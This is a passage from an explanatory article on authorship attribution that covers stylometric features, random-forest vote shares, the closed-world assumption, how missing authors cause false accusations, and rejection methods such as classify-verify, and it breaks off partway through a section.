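# Closed-world and open-world authorship attribution: how classifiers handle unknown authors

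## How an attribution classifier works and why it always names someone

Authorship attribution is the task of inferring from style who wrote a text, a piece of source code or a compiled program. It relies on stylometry, the measurement of style, such as how often a writer uses certain words or letter sequences, or how a programmer indents, names variables or nests loops. In the early 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used word counts to settle who wrote twelve *Federalist Papers* that both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had claimed. Researchers have since applied stylometry to blogs, student assignments, malware and open-source software.

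Most attribution systems today are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new items into a fixed set of classes. In attribution, each class is a person. The analyst gathers known samples by everyone who might have written the disputed item and trains the classifier on them. These people form the candidate set. When given the disputed item, the classifier always names one of them because it has no class for anybody else.

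### Turning style into numbers

A text has to be converted into a row of numbers before a classifier can use it. One simple method that works surprisingly well for prose is to count character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. The word "then" contains the bigrams (n = 2) "th", "he" and "en". Stolerman, Overdorf and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Closed-World Assumption in Stylometric Authorship Attribution*, used only the 500 most common character bigrams. On writings by 45 authors, this gave an F1 score of 0.93 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.83 for a much more elaborate feature set called Writeprints. On 50 blogs, the same bigrams reached only 0.64. Bigrams also reflect subject matter, since someone writing about taxes will produce more "ax" than someone writing about dogs. Whether style and content can be separated at all is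 an open question, according to Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*.

Source code offers more to measure. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) combined three kinds of feature. Layout features include whether indented lines begin with tabs or spaces and whether an opening brace gets its own line. Lexical features count words, including keywords and variable names, along with comments and functions. Syntactic features come from the abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program nest inside one another. An if-statement, for example, is a node with its condition and consequences below it. The tree shows habits that a word count misses, such as deep nesting or long chains of assignments, and it stays the same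 when someone reformats the file or deletes the comments.

For 250 programmers with nine files each, this recipe yields about 120,000 features, most of them zero in any given file. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore kept only the features with positive information gain,

IG(A, M) = H(A) − H(A | M),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the author (Shannon entropy) before looking at feature M, and H(A | M) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Only 928 features survived, 44% of them syntactic, 1% layout and the rest lexical. In a separate test on 62 programmers, the syntactic features alone gave 96% accuracy, the layout and lexical features together 89%, and the full set 98%.

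### Turning numbers into votes

The classifier in that work is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the features. To grow a tree, the algorithm draws N training files at random, with replacement, from the N available. At each branching point, it picks a small random subset of the features and splits on the one with the highest information gain. This randomness makes the trees differ, so their errors partly cancel out. To classify an anonymous file, the algorithm follows each tree's questions to a leaf labeled with an author's name, which counts as that tree's vote. Random forests need few samples per author, which is why *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (2020) uses one when there are too few samples to train a neural network.

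Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used 300 trees. The confidence in an author is the fraction of trees that voted for that author.

Suppose an analyst trains such a forest on three programmers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and gives it two anonymous files. Ana wrote one of them. Dmitri, who is not on the list, wrote the other. The votes might fall like this (the numbers are invented):

| File | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
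|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Ana | 210 (0.70) | 60 (0.20) | 30 (0.10) | 300 (1.00) |
| Written by Dmitri | 165 (0.55) | 84 (0.28) | 51 (0.17) | 300 (1.00) |

Dmitri's file gets 300 votes like any other, and all of them go to people who did not write it, because every leaf in every tree is labeled with one of the three candidates' names. Ana gets the most votes, with 55%. Perhaps she is the only candidate who indents with tabs, as Dmitri does. Many other programmers also use tabs, but none of their files is in the training data. The classifier also ignores any habit unique to Dmitri. Since none of the three candidates has that habit, it cannot help distinguish them, so its information gain is zero and the selection step discards it. The top score therefore shows which candidate is closest, but not whether that candidate is a close match.

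The number of candidates also affects how to interpret the highest share. Because the shares sum to one, the highest can never be less than one divided by the number of candidates. If the classifier is retrained without Chloe, either Ana or Ben must score at least 50% on Dmitri's file. A confidence of 50% is therefore the minimum with two candidates, but 800 times the minimum with 1,600.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues note that the vote shares are never negative and always add up to one, and on that ground they treat them as probabilities. This is fine as far as it goes, but the shares are at best probabilities on the condition that the author is on the list. What an investigator wants to know is

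P(Ana wrote it) = P(the author is on the list) × P(Ana wrote it, if the author is on the list),

and the forest speaks only to the second factor. If, given everything known about the file, there is an even chance that its author is on the list, Ana's 55% shrinks to 27.5%. Even the second factor is only as good as the forest's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches the frequency of being right.

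The same thing happens with other scoring methods. According to an answer on the scikit-learn mailing list (*random forests and multil-class probability*), that Python library averages the mix of authors in each tree's leaf instead of taking one vote per tree, and the averages still sum to one. Stolerman and colleagues converted the outputs of a different classifier, a support vector machine, into probabilities that also sum to one over the suspects, and they call the winning suspect the "least-worst" choice.

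### Four tasks and one overused phrase

The closed-world assumption is that the true author of every test sample is in the candidate set. Under the open-world assumption, the author may be someone for whom the system has no samples. An author is "known" if they are in the candidate set and "unknown" otherwise, even if they are famous.

What the analyst has to hand, and which answers the system may give, separate four tasks:

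| Task | Input | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution (closed-set) | A sample and a candidate set | One of the candidates |
| Open-set attribution | A sample and a candidate set | One of the candidates, or "unknown" |
| Verification | A sample and known work by one named author, or just two samples | Same author, or not |
| Attribution with no candidate set | A sample alone | Any name at all |

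Open-set attribution systems usually use a rejection threshold, a confidence or similarity score below which they answer "unknown". Picking the best of several candidates only requires ranking them for one text. But the same threshold applies to every text, so, as Miralles-González and colleagues point out, the scores must also be comparable from one text to the next.

Two more quantities matter when test samples can come from unknown authors. The in-set share, p, is the fraction of test samples written by known authors. The false accusation rate is the share of samples by unknown authors that the system assigns to a candidate. A plain closed-set classifier has a false accusation rate of 100%, whatever its accuracy.

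The literature uses "open world" for every row of the table except the first. Stolerman and colleagues define the open-world problem as identifying an author without a list of candidates, and they consider a list plus the answer "unknown" a mixture of open and closed. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues apply the label both to malware forensics with a rejection threshold and to verification. In *OCEAN*, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2024) reserve it for deciding whether two samples share an author when the system has no prior samples from either author, and they call systems that only answer "known" or "unknown" "semi-open". *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) also uses the term for previously unseen authors.

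Studies that apply language models to prose have moved the term "open-world" back towards meaning that the system is given no list of candidate authors. *Open-World Authorship Attribution* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a task in which a system searches the internet for candidates and then names the author of an anonymous research paper. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) uses the term in much the same sense. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) omits the search and gives a model only the text.

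A system said to "work in the open world" may therefore have any of several abilities, and success at one is no evidence of success at another. From here on, "open world" refers only to the assumption about the author, and the tasks are called by their names in the table.

### When a closed list is defensible

A closed list is reasonable when facts outside the sample limit who could have written it, most clearly when two people dispute who wrote a file. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a programmer who works for hire without a written contract, and later both the programmer and the client claim the code. They imitated such disputes with 60 pairs of programmers, nine files each, and the random forest picked the right programmer every time. The assumption still needs checking in a real dispute, because either party may have copied the file from a third person.

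The other standard example is a programming class, which Gray, Sgandurra and Cavallaro (2021), in *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries*, cite as a case where all the authors are known beforehand. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues imagine a professor who suspects that a former student wrote a current student's assignment, finds the closest match in last year's submissions, and calls both students in for "gentle questioning". The class list covers every possible author in a supervised exam, but a relative, a paid stranger or a language model may have written a student's homework. Yemets and Horváth (2026), in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, say the closed-set assumption is too strong for the situation teachers face, since a teacher often wants to know only whether a program fits the student's own earlier work.

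Even a complete list of candidates doesn't guarantee that the classifier can tell them apart. Yemets and Horváth trained the same neural model, CodeBERT, on contest code and on coursework. Among 1,000 very active contestants, it named the right author 70.7% of the time. Among 690 students solving four fully specified tasks, it was right 0.2% of the time, where blind guessing gives 0.14%, and among 812 students with free-form projects it did worse than guessing. Some signal remained in smaller groups, and a different model was right 17.6% of the time among 100 students. Beginners write short programs from shared templates, and their habits are still forming.

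With malware the closed list has much less going for it. Its authors hide, because what they do is illegal, and an analyst who draws up suspects from earlier malware or public repositories cannot be sure that the culprit is among them. (All the systems that Gray and colleagues reviewed make the closed-world assumption anyway.)

Attributing anonymous contributions to software or online debate is just as much an open-world problem, though the literature does not always treat it as one. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. An analyst with a set of suspects and code by each could compare that code with the first versions of Bitcoin, which they class as a closed-world task. But the list of suspects is only the analyst's guess, and Nakamoto may not be on it. Stolerman and colleagues note that the number of possible suspects online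 can be virtually unbounded. If the true author is missing from the list, the classifier names an innocent person who is on it.

### How common the assumption is

Most research on identifying programmers from their code assumes that the true author is among the known candidates. Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026), in *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry*, screened 135 publications on identifying programmers from source code and kept 47, published between 2012 and 2025. Closed-world attribution dominates these studies, and only two deal with verification alone. Random forests appear in 23 of them, often alongside neural networks. The survey sorts tasks into attribution and verification and defines attribution as a choice among known candidates, so it doesn't separately count systems that can return "unknown". Mächtle and colleagues do make this distinction in a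 table of 13 earlier systems for source code or binaries, which they selected without a systematic search. They list eight as closed-world, four as semi-open and one as fully open.

The studies also concentrate on a few data sources. Of the 47 studies, 25 use Google Code Jam, a programming contest whose solutions are public, and 15 use GitHub, the next most common source. Google launched the contest in 2003 and held its farewell rounds on 15 April 2023, so the collection no longer grows (Google, 2023). Mächtle and colleagues count 46,223 authors and about 513,000 distinct functions in it.

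Programming contest data are useful for studying style because everyone solves the same problems. If Bob writes a project's user interface and Alice its network code, a classifier can separate them by what their code does and learn nothing about style. Contest data largely remove that shortcut. They also remove much of what makes real code hard to attribute, such as several people editing one file or a house style that everyone must follow. *Git Blame Who?* (2017), which works with code fragments from GitHub, calls such settings "laboratory conditions". Some contest files also contain an automatic comment giving the author's name.

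Having a lot of code from each person also inflates the results. Yemets and Horváth got 70.7% accuracy with very active contestants but 11.3% with a set of 1,000 contestants who had only ten solutions each, although the two sets also came from different archives.

The standard experiment on these data makes the closed-world assumption true by design. Researchers hold back some of each contestant's files and train on the rest, so every test file's author is in the candidate set. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used this method to get their best-known results, 98% accuracy with 250 programmers and 94% with 1,600.

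## Checking whether the candidate list can be trusted

Standard experiments set p, the share of texts whose true author is on the candidate list, to 100%. In a real case, no one controls p, although it affects the result as much as the classifier does.

### What a missing author does to accuracy

Call the closed-world accuracy a. This is the share of samples by known authors that the classifier gets right. A sample comes from a known author with probability p, and then the classifier is right with probability a. With probability 1 − p it comes from an unknown author, and then the classifier is never right. So

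overall accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × 0 = p × a.

Stolerman and colleagues use this rule as the baseline for classify-verify, their method for rejecting doubtful matches. Their plain classifier scores 0.928 when every author is known, so it scores 0.464 when half the documents are by writers outside the list.

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate in closed-world tests, and an analyst runs it on 1,000 files with p = 0.3:

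| | Files | Right name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| By known authors | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| By unknown authors | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 285 | 715 |

When this classifier names an author, it is right 28.5% of the time. Even a classifier that correctly identified every text by a listed candidate would fix only 15 of the 715 errors.

The 95% was measured only on samples by people on the list, so it provides no information about p, and accuracy in use could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. A bigger test of the same kind would only measure the 95% more precisely. Stolerman and colleagues write that analysts have "no way of knowing when widening their suspect pool is required".

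Closed-world errors are also a poor guide to the errors a classifier makes when the true author is missing from the list. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, found that, in one set of four Reddit users, the comments their classifier got wrong were further from the author's average style than the ones it got right (a cosine distance of 0.95 against 0.84). The misattributed comments were mostly out of character for the people who wrote them. When the author isn't on the list, the classifier also misattributes comments written in their usual style.

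### Who gets the blame

The wrong names don't fall evenly on the candidates. Represent a candidate by the average of their samples, a point c in the space of features, and suppose that strangers' samples scatter around a population average μ. The expected squared distance from a stranger's sample X to the candidate is

E‖X − c‖² = E‖X − μ‖² + ‖c − μ‖².

The first term is the same for every candidate. The second is smallest for the candidate nearest the average, so the person with the most ordinary style is, on average, the closest match for a stranger. People with a broad style also risk being wrongly matched. If someone's known code ranges from terse scripts to large libraries, the classifier assigns them a large region, and more strangers' files will fall in it.

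*Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian, 2025) measured the first of these effects. The study used five models that turn writing into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar samples close together. It ranked up to 111,396 candidates by similarity to each query and counted how often each candidate reached the top ten. With the worst model, the most affected Reddit user reached the top ten 39 times as often as chance would predict. With all five models, candidates near the centre of the embedding space ranked higher on average.

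An accurate model can still list some authors too often. LUAR, for example, ranked the true author of a blog in its top eight 97% of the time, yet 821 of the 9,000 bloggers appeared in its top ten more than twice as often as expected. The true author was always in the pool in these tests, so they measured how often wrong authors ranked near the true one. If the true author is missing from the pool, a wrong author ranks first.

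Across texts by many unknown authors, a candidate with an average style is at risk of being wrongly named. For one particular unknown author, the candidate most at risk is whoever resembles that author. Wyss and Overdorf tested this directly by removing the true author from lists of 4, 8 or 16 Reddit users. Their classifier tended to choose someone of the same gender as the true author and, at least on the longer lists, the same generation. The tendency to choose a similar person was strongest among non-native English speakers who shared a native language. They had found no demographic bias on the same kind of data when the true author was on the list.

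### Why a longer list helps only so much

Adding possible authors to the candidate list raises p, the share of files whose author is on the list, but lowers a, the classifier's accuracy on those files, because it has more people to tell apart. The CodeBERT model that Yemets and Horváth trained on contest code named the right author 92.6% of the time among 10 candidates and 70.7% among 1,000. At those accuracies, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises overall accuracy only if p rises by a factor of more than 1.31. If p doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, overall accuracy rises from 28% to 42%, but the 40% of files whose author is not on the list still get a wrong name.

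Short prose is harder to attribute. Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2013), in *Authorship Attribution*, matched 500-word blog extracts against 10,000 bloggers and got 46% right with a simple similarity measure, which they call inadequate for forensic work.

Adding people who are not suspects to the candidate list helps somewhat. If someone outside the list wrote the sample, it will sometimes match one of these added people best, and then no suspect is blamed. But p reaches 1 only if the list includes everyone who could have written the sample, and nobody can draw up such a list for an anonymous online post.

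### A test on Victorian magazines

Badirli, Borgo Ton and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals*, on a case where the list is certain to be incomplete. Victorian magazines printed almost 90% of their articles anonymously or under pseudonyms. Well-known writers produced fewer than half of them, and thousands of obscure contributors wrote the rest. Scholars have since identified many of these writers from letters, publishers' accounts and similar records. The resulting *Wellesley Index* is an independent check because it does not rely on style.

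The known authors were 36 novelists, including Dickens, George Eliot and Hardy, with 595 novels between them. The unknown authors were ten other novelists with 23 novels between them. Five of these ten authors were used to tune the system and the other five to test it. The features were counts of the 1,000 most common English words in passages of 100 sentences.

With only the 36 known novelists in the test, the mean F1 score was 0.98. For the open-set test, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each novelist to answer whether a passage was by that person. If all 36 said no, the system answered "unknown". They ran it on passages from novels and then on real magazine essays from 1837 and 1838:

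| | Novel passages | Magazine essays |
|---|---|---|
| By known authors | 8,949 | 6 |
| By unknown authors | 365 | 21 |
| In-set share | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Known authors wrongly rejected | 569 | 4 |
| Unknown authors correctly rejected | 294 | 18 |
| Unknown authors given a known name | 71 | 3 |

On the novels, F1 for the known authors fell from 0.98 to 0.91, and only 34% of the "unknown" answers were correct. The option to reject was a poor trade at this in-set share. Nearly every passage was by someone on the list, so a plain classifier would have been right about 94% of the time (0.96 × 0.98, treating F1 as accuracy). Rejection prevented 294 false attributions but also threw out 569 passages by known authors, most of which a plain classifier would probably have named correctly. It threw out half the passages by Charlotte Brontë, who had only two novels in the training data.

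The essays are closer to the real problem. A plain classifier could have got at most 6 of the 27 right. The open-set system got 20 right: it named the correct author for two and rejected 18 whose authors were not on the candidate list. The gap is wide, although 27 essays is a small sample.

The 71 wrongly attributed passages were spread unevenly among the candidates. Fourteen of the novelists received none, while Charlotte Brontë received 16, all from *Wuthering Heights* by her sister Emily, who was not on the list. Doubling the vocabulary to 2,000 words cut the wrongful rejections from 569 to 368, but raised the number of *Wuthering Heights* passages attributed to Charlotte to 18. With the larger vocabulary, the system correctly attributed all 131 whole test novels by known authors and rejected all 12 by unknown ones, but disputed samples are rarely that long.

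One of the three misattributed essays, "The Marine Ghost", shows why such results should be read with caution. The *Index* credits it to Edward Howard, but the system attributed it to Frederick Marryat, who had been Howard's naval captain and later his editor. Marryat, a pioneer of the sea story, was on the candidate list and Howard was not, which is enough to explain the result. It may also, as Badirli and colleagues suggest, challenge the *Index* or at least show Marryat's deep influence on Howard's style.

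### What an employer should settle first

An analyst can do a lot to check the candidate list before running a classifier. *Git Blame Who?* opens with the example of an employer trying to find out which programmer is behind an anonymous account. Many employers' contracts claim their programmers' related work as company property, and a programmer who contributes to an open-source project without permission can lose their job. The study treats the employees as the full set of suspects. In tests with 106 programmers from GitHub, it reports 99% accuracy given at least 15 code fragments from the account.

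So a can be excellent, and the employer's first job is to estimate p from evidence that has nothing to do with style. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 people use the open-source library, 100 of them are on the company's staff, and each user is equally likely to own the account. Then p is 0.05, and a classifier that is 99% accurate on listed authors names the right person about 5% of the time. If the anonymous code also mentions an internal tool that only the 100 current employees and 25 former employees and contractors know about, p rises to 0.8, and the name is right 79% of the time. An employer who can't estimate p precisely can use a range. If p is between 0.6 and 0.9, the name is right 59% to 89% of the time.

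The next step is to list everyone who could have done it but is missing from the training data. The list should include the 25 former employees and contractors, as well as current staff with too little code to learn from, who are easier to overlook. *Git Blame Who?* collected data on 1,178 programmers but kept only 106, mainly because it needed at least 150 usable fragments from each. A company with the same requirement might exclude much of its own staff, possibly including the person it is looking for.

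*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) describes a similar case, in which the games company Machine Zone sued the anonymous author of a critical review on the employer-rating site Glassdoor. Wang imagines the company training a classifier on staff emails and reports, and simulates this with writing by 17 people from a research collection. The classifier ranked the true author first with a probability of only 0.18, against 0.06 for a random guess. That was enough to identify the author because Wang had included them among the 17. Glassdoor also takes reviews from former employees, so the company could not have been sure that its candidates included the reviewer.

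Last comes the question of what each kind of mistake would cost. Let F be the cost of accusing an innocent person, M the cost of missing a true match, and q the chance that the name is right. Accusing costs (1 − q) × F on average, and doing nothing costs q × M. Accusing is the cheaper option only if

q > F / (F + M).

If firing an innocent programmer is ten times as bad as letting the real contributor go undetected, q must exceed 0.91. With a at 0.99, p must then be above 0.92, so the employer in the invented example, whose p is 0.8, should not act on the name alone. If firing an innocent programmer is a hundred times as bad, no value of p is high enough. *Git Blame Who?* says that missed matches are often less harmful than false ones. That seems right for an employer who would lose only a claim to some code, but it would be wrong if the account were planting a back door in software that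 hospitals use.

The employer could lower F by responding more mildly, either by treating the name as a reason to check access logs or by asking for a shortlist instead of a single name. But a shortlist can also harm innocent people, because being a suspect can bring unwelcome scrutiny, as Alipoormolabashi and colleagues point out. With 1,000 contestants, Yemets and Horváth's model put the right author in its top ten 88.2% of the time. Every ten-name list contains at least nine innocent people, and at p = 0.3 nearly three-quarters of the lists would contain ten.

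### When a closed list is good enough

Other evidence can sometimes narrow the candidates to a short list that almost certainly includes the true author. If server records show that the anonymous code came from a machine that only three employees could use, p is close to 1, and three people are usually much easier to tell apart than 106. Koppel and colleagues regard attribution within a small, closed group as a problem that established methods can solve, with accuracy very close to 100% for two candidates and plenty of text. Short samples are still hard. The better methods correctly attributed roughly 80% of a set of emails between Koppel and Schler, some only one word long. Wang also accepts that a closed list is often a valid assumption, but prefers verification when the analyst knows only some of the possible authors.

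In such a case, allowing the answer "unknown" can do more harm than good. Three of the magazine essays in the Victorian test were by Dickens. A closed-set classifier would have attributed all three to him, but the open-set system labeled two of them "unknown".

The evidence used to narrow the candidate list has to be independent of style. A manager who picks three suspects because their code looks like the anonymous code does not raise p the way the server records do. If the real author is someone else, those three are the people a classifier was already most likely to blame.

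## Rejecting a doubtful match

A system with a rejection threshold answers "unknown" when its best match looks weak. It can still make three errors: assigning an outsider's text to a candidate, assigning a known author's text to the wrong candidate, and answering "unknown" when the author is on the list. A stricter threshold makes the first two errors rarer and the third more common. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) reports this trade-off with up to 100,000 candidates. Declining to guess raised precision (the share of attributions that are correct) and lowered recall (the share of all texts that are attributed to the right author).

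Decision theory has a standard answer, called Chow's rule. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, describe it as rejecting whenever the expected cost of the best answer exceeds the cost of rejecting. Let P1 be the probability of the likeliest candidate. If a wrong name costs 1 and "unknown" costs r, the system should answer "unknown" when

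1 − P1 > r.

With r = 0.3, the rule names someone only if P1 is at least 0.7. But P1 has to allow for unknown authors, which a closed-set classifier's P1 does not. Erlygin and colleagues deal with this by giving unknown authors their own probability, which requires assuming in advance how common such authors are. Most authorship systems skip that step and apply a threshold to whatever score the classifier produces. The theory doesn't guarantee that this will work, so the evidence for each score has to come from experiments.

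### Scores from the classifier's own output

The simplest score is P1 itself. In the invented example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, Ana's file had a P1 of 0.70 and the outsider Dmitri's had 0.55, so a threshold of 0.6 would accept the first and reject the second. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) still uses P1 as a standard baseline and describes open-set methods for text as less developed than those for images.

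A second score is the gap between the top two candidates, P1 − P2. It is 0.50 for Ana's file and 0.27 for Dmitri's. With only two candidates, the gap equals 2 × P1 − 1, so it gives no information beyond P1. With three or more, it can distinguish between texts that have the same P1. For example, if Ana scores 0.40, she is nearly tied with Ben if he scores 0.38, but she is the clear favourite if nobody else scores above 0.05.

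Both scores are still relative, so an outsider who resembles one candidate much more than the others will get a high P1 and a wide gap even if the match is poor.

The third score, Gap-Conf, starts from one classifier per candidate, as in the Victorian magazine test. Each classifier decides between "this author" and "somebody else", and q is the probability it assigns to "this author". The q values don't have to sum to one, so all of them can be low, as one would hope for an outsider. Gap-Conf is the highest q minus the second highest. This subtraction discards the absolute level of the q values, which is the useful part. Values of 0.95 and 0.90 give the same gap as 0.08 and 0.03, although the first pair suggests a listed author whose style is close to another candidate's and the second suggests someone who isn't on the list. The Victorian system kept the absolute level, since it returned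 "unknown" when every classifier chose "somebody else".

Even a high q is relative, because the classifier learns what "somebody else" looks like from the other candidates. Stolerman and colleagues point out that a "yes" from this kind of model means only that the document is closer to the author than to those particular people.

### Distance to the author's usual style

A distance score needs no other candidates at all. The analyst averages the features of the author's known documents into a profile M, measures the same features in the disputed document, F, and computes the cosine distance

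d(A, D) = 1 − (M · F) / (‖M‖ ‖F‖).

The distance d is 0 when the features occur in the same proportions and grows as the proportions diverge. The system accepts the author if d is below a threshold t.

A single threshold treats consistent and erratic writers alike, and Stolerman and colleagues tried two corrections. The first works feature by feature. It divides each difference between document and profile by the standard deviation of that feature in the author's own writing. Suppose "th" makes up 3.0% of an author's bigrams and 3.3% of the document's. If the author's rate normally varies by 0.1 points, the document is three standard deviations away. If it varies by 0.6 points, the document is only half a standard deviation away. (The paper describes the effect the wrong way round at one point, but dividing by a small number does make the distance larger, as intended.)

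The second correction works author by author. Let δ_A be the average distance between pairs of the author's own documents. The system then accepts the author if

d(A, D) − δ_A < t.

Suppose t = 0.02 and a document lies at distance 0.12 from a candidate author. If the author's own documents lie 0.05 apart, the match fails because 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07, which exceeds t. If they lie 0.15 apart, it passes. Subtracting the distance between an author's own documents is fair to versatile writers whose real work would otherwise fail, but it also makes the test more likely to wrongly attribute a stranger's document to them.

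The corrections did not always help when Stolerman and colleagues compared every test document with every author's profile in two collections, one of formal essays and one of blogs. On the essays, the feature-by-feature correction beat the plain distance at false-positive rates of 5% and above. On the blogs, the plain distance beat both corrected versions, probably because the essays are cleaner and more consistent, which makes an author's normal variation more informative there. Adding the author-by-author correction to the feature-by-feature one helped only at false-positive rates above 27% on essays and 22% on blogs, which are far too high to justify accusing anyone.

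Even a 5% false-match rate is high if the analyst tests every candidate. With 45 candidates, a document by someone outside the group would match about two of them on average (45 × 0.05 = 2.25).

A score's distance from the threshold can be a poor guide to whether the decision is correct. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, tested this guide with learned embeddings in place of word or letter counts. Their candidate set had 100 authors with three documents each, and the test added documents by 100 outsiders. They filtered out the decisions nearest the threshold first. At a threshold that let through 10% of the outsiders' documents, this removed mistakes slightly less well than filtering at random (−0.10 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect). At looser thresholds, it scored between 0.36 and 0.50.

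Systems probably reject some true matches because a known author has written something out of character. Such a text can be so far from its author's profile that the system rejects it by a wide margin.

### Agreement across features or passages

If a match is real, it should survive a change in how the analyst measures style. Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2011), in *Authorship attribution in the wild*, turned this idea into a score for cases with thousands of candidates, where the true author might be missing. In their later account, Koppel and colleagues represent each text by the frequencies of 100,000 character sequences and proceed as follows:

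1. Pick 40% of the features at random.
2. Find the candidate whose known writing is most similar to the disputed text on those features.
3. Repeat 100 times, and score each candidate by the share of rounds that candidate wins.
4. Name the top candidate if the score exceeds the threshold. Otherwise answer "Don't Know".

An unrelated author may win on a few selections of features but is unlikely to keep winning. With 1,000 candidates, 500-word extracts and a threshold of 0.90, precision was 93.2% and recall 39.3%. For every 1,000 extracts by listed authors, that means about 393 right names, 29 wrong ones and 578 refusals. (A random forest's vote share is a cousin of this score, because each tree also works from random selections of features.)

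A long text allows a different check, which is to cut it up and see whether the pieces point to the same person. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *More than Word Frequencies*, classified the opening words of each chapter of a book separately. If a share s of the pieces goes to one of n candidates, the confidence in that candidate is

(s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

The corrected score is 0 if the candidate gets no more than an even share of the pieces and 1 if the candidate gets all of them. The correction matters because the same raw percentage means less when there are few candidates. The system names an author if exactly one candidate reaches the threshold.

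With ten candidates, 400-word pieces and a threshold of 0.5, Chen and colleagues correctly attributed 14 of 15 books by candidates and rejected all 20 books by outsiders. Some of these results were close. Edith Wharton was not a candidate, but the system assigned seven of the 13 pieces of *The House of Mirth* to the novelist David Graham Phillips, for a confidence of 0.487. With one more piece, it would have wrongly attributed the book to him. Gene Stratton-Porter was a candidate, and *Freckles* scored exactly 0.500, with 11 pieces out of 20, so the system would have rejected it if she had received one fewer.

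It wrongly rejected only one book, Henry James's *The Europeans*. It attributed just one of the book's 12 pieces to James and four to Theodore Dreiser. Chen and colleagues suggest that James's style had changed a lot between the book, which dates from 1878, and the training text, which dates from 1909.

### Classify-verify

Stolerman and colleagues combined a closed-set classifier with these scores in a method they call classify-verify. The classifier first picks the most likely candidate. A verifier then compares that candidate's score with the threshold and either accepts the name or replaces it with "unknown".

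The classifier runs first because classifiers are better than verifiers at choosing among candidates. The verifier then tests only the top candidate, which avoids comparing a document with 45 people and getting two matches by chance. Chance matches can still occur when the true author isn't among the candidates. The top candidate is then the one whose writing most resembles the true author's, so a verifier will accept that person more often than a randomly chosen candidate. If the true author is a candidate but the classifier ranks them second, the verifier can reject the wrong person but can't identify the right one.

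Stolerman and colleagues give three ways to choose the threshold. One is for the analyst to set it by hand, as strictly as the case requires. Another is an automatic search, which the analyst can use if p, the in-set share, is known. The search runs the whole method on the training data with many thresholds and keeps the one with the best F1 score at that p.

The third way is for when p is unknown. Suppose a threshold t gives a score S_in(t) on documents by known authors and S_out(t) on documents by outsiders. The overall score is, at least roughly, the weighted average

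S(t) = p × S_in(t) + (1 − p) × S_out(t).

A looser threshold raises the first term and lowers the second. At the threshold where the two scores are equal, p drops out, so the system does equally well whatever the share of outsiders. Stolerman and colleagues call this the robust threshold and find it where the F1 curves for p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 cross. It protects the average score against a wrong guess about p, but it doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. If the two scores meet at 75%, the system wrongly attributes about a quarter of outsiders' texts to known authors, which may be unacceptable.

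The experiments used two corpora. One was the Extended-Brennan-Greenstadt corpus of business and academic essays, with 45 authors and at least 6,500 words from each. The other was a set of 50 blogs with at least 7,500 words each, drawn from 44 million posts that the company Spinn3r collected in August and September 2008. Every test document went through the system twice, once with its author among the candidates and once without. The results for p = 0.5, with the threshold tuned to that value, were:

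| Score used by the verifier | F1, essays | F1, blogs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.749 | 0.869 |
| Gap-Conf | 0.799 | 0.819 |
| P1 | 0.868 | 0.880 |
| P1 − P2 | 0.873 | 0.869 |
| No verifier (closed-set classifier) | 0.464 | 0.320 |

The closed-set classifier scored 0.928 on the essays when every author was known, so rejection recovers most of the loss caused by unknown authors. The two simplest scores do best or nearly best on both corpora. The distance row slightly overstates how well its method works, because Stolerman and colleagues chose the feature-by-feature correction for the essays and the plain distance for the blogs after seeing which did better on each.

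With the robust threshold, most of the scores stayed at about 0.7 or above for nearly every p from 0.1 to 0.9, and P1 − P2 was the most reliable. On the essays, the method clearly beat the closed-set classifier only when p was below 0.7. Above that, outsiders are rare enough that always naming a candidate does about as well. On blogs, the distance score fell to roughly the level of the closed-set classifier at p = 0.5. The same score had reached 0.869 with a tuned threshold, so the drop was due to a badly placed threshold.

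Stolerman and colleagues warn that the classifier's scores may have performed best because these tests had a large number of candidates. Distance may do better with fewer candidates, and it is the only one of the four methods that works when the analyst has writing by just one suspect.

### When "unknown" counts as a right answer

In the blog column, classify-verify scored 0.88 when outsiders wrote half the documents, while the underlying classifier scored only 0.64 with no outsiders. This is odd, because outsiders make the task harder.

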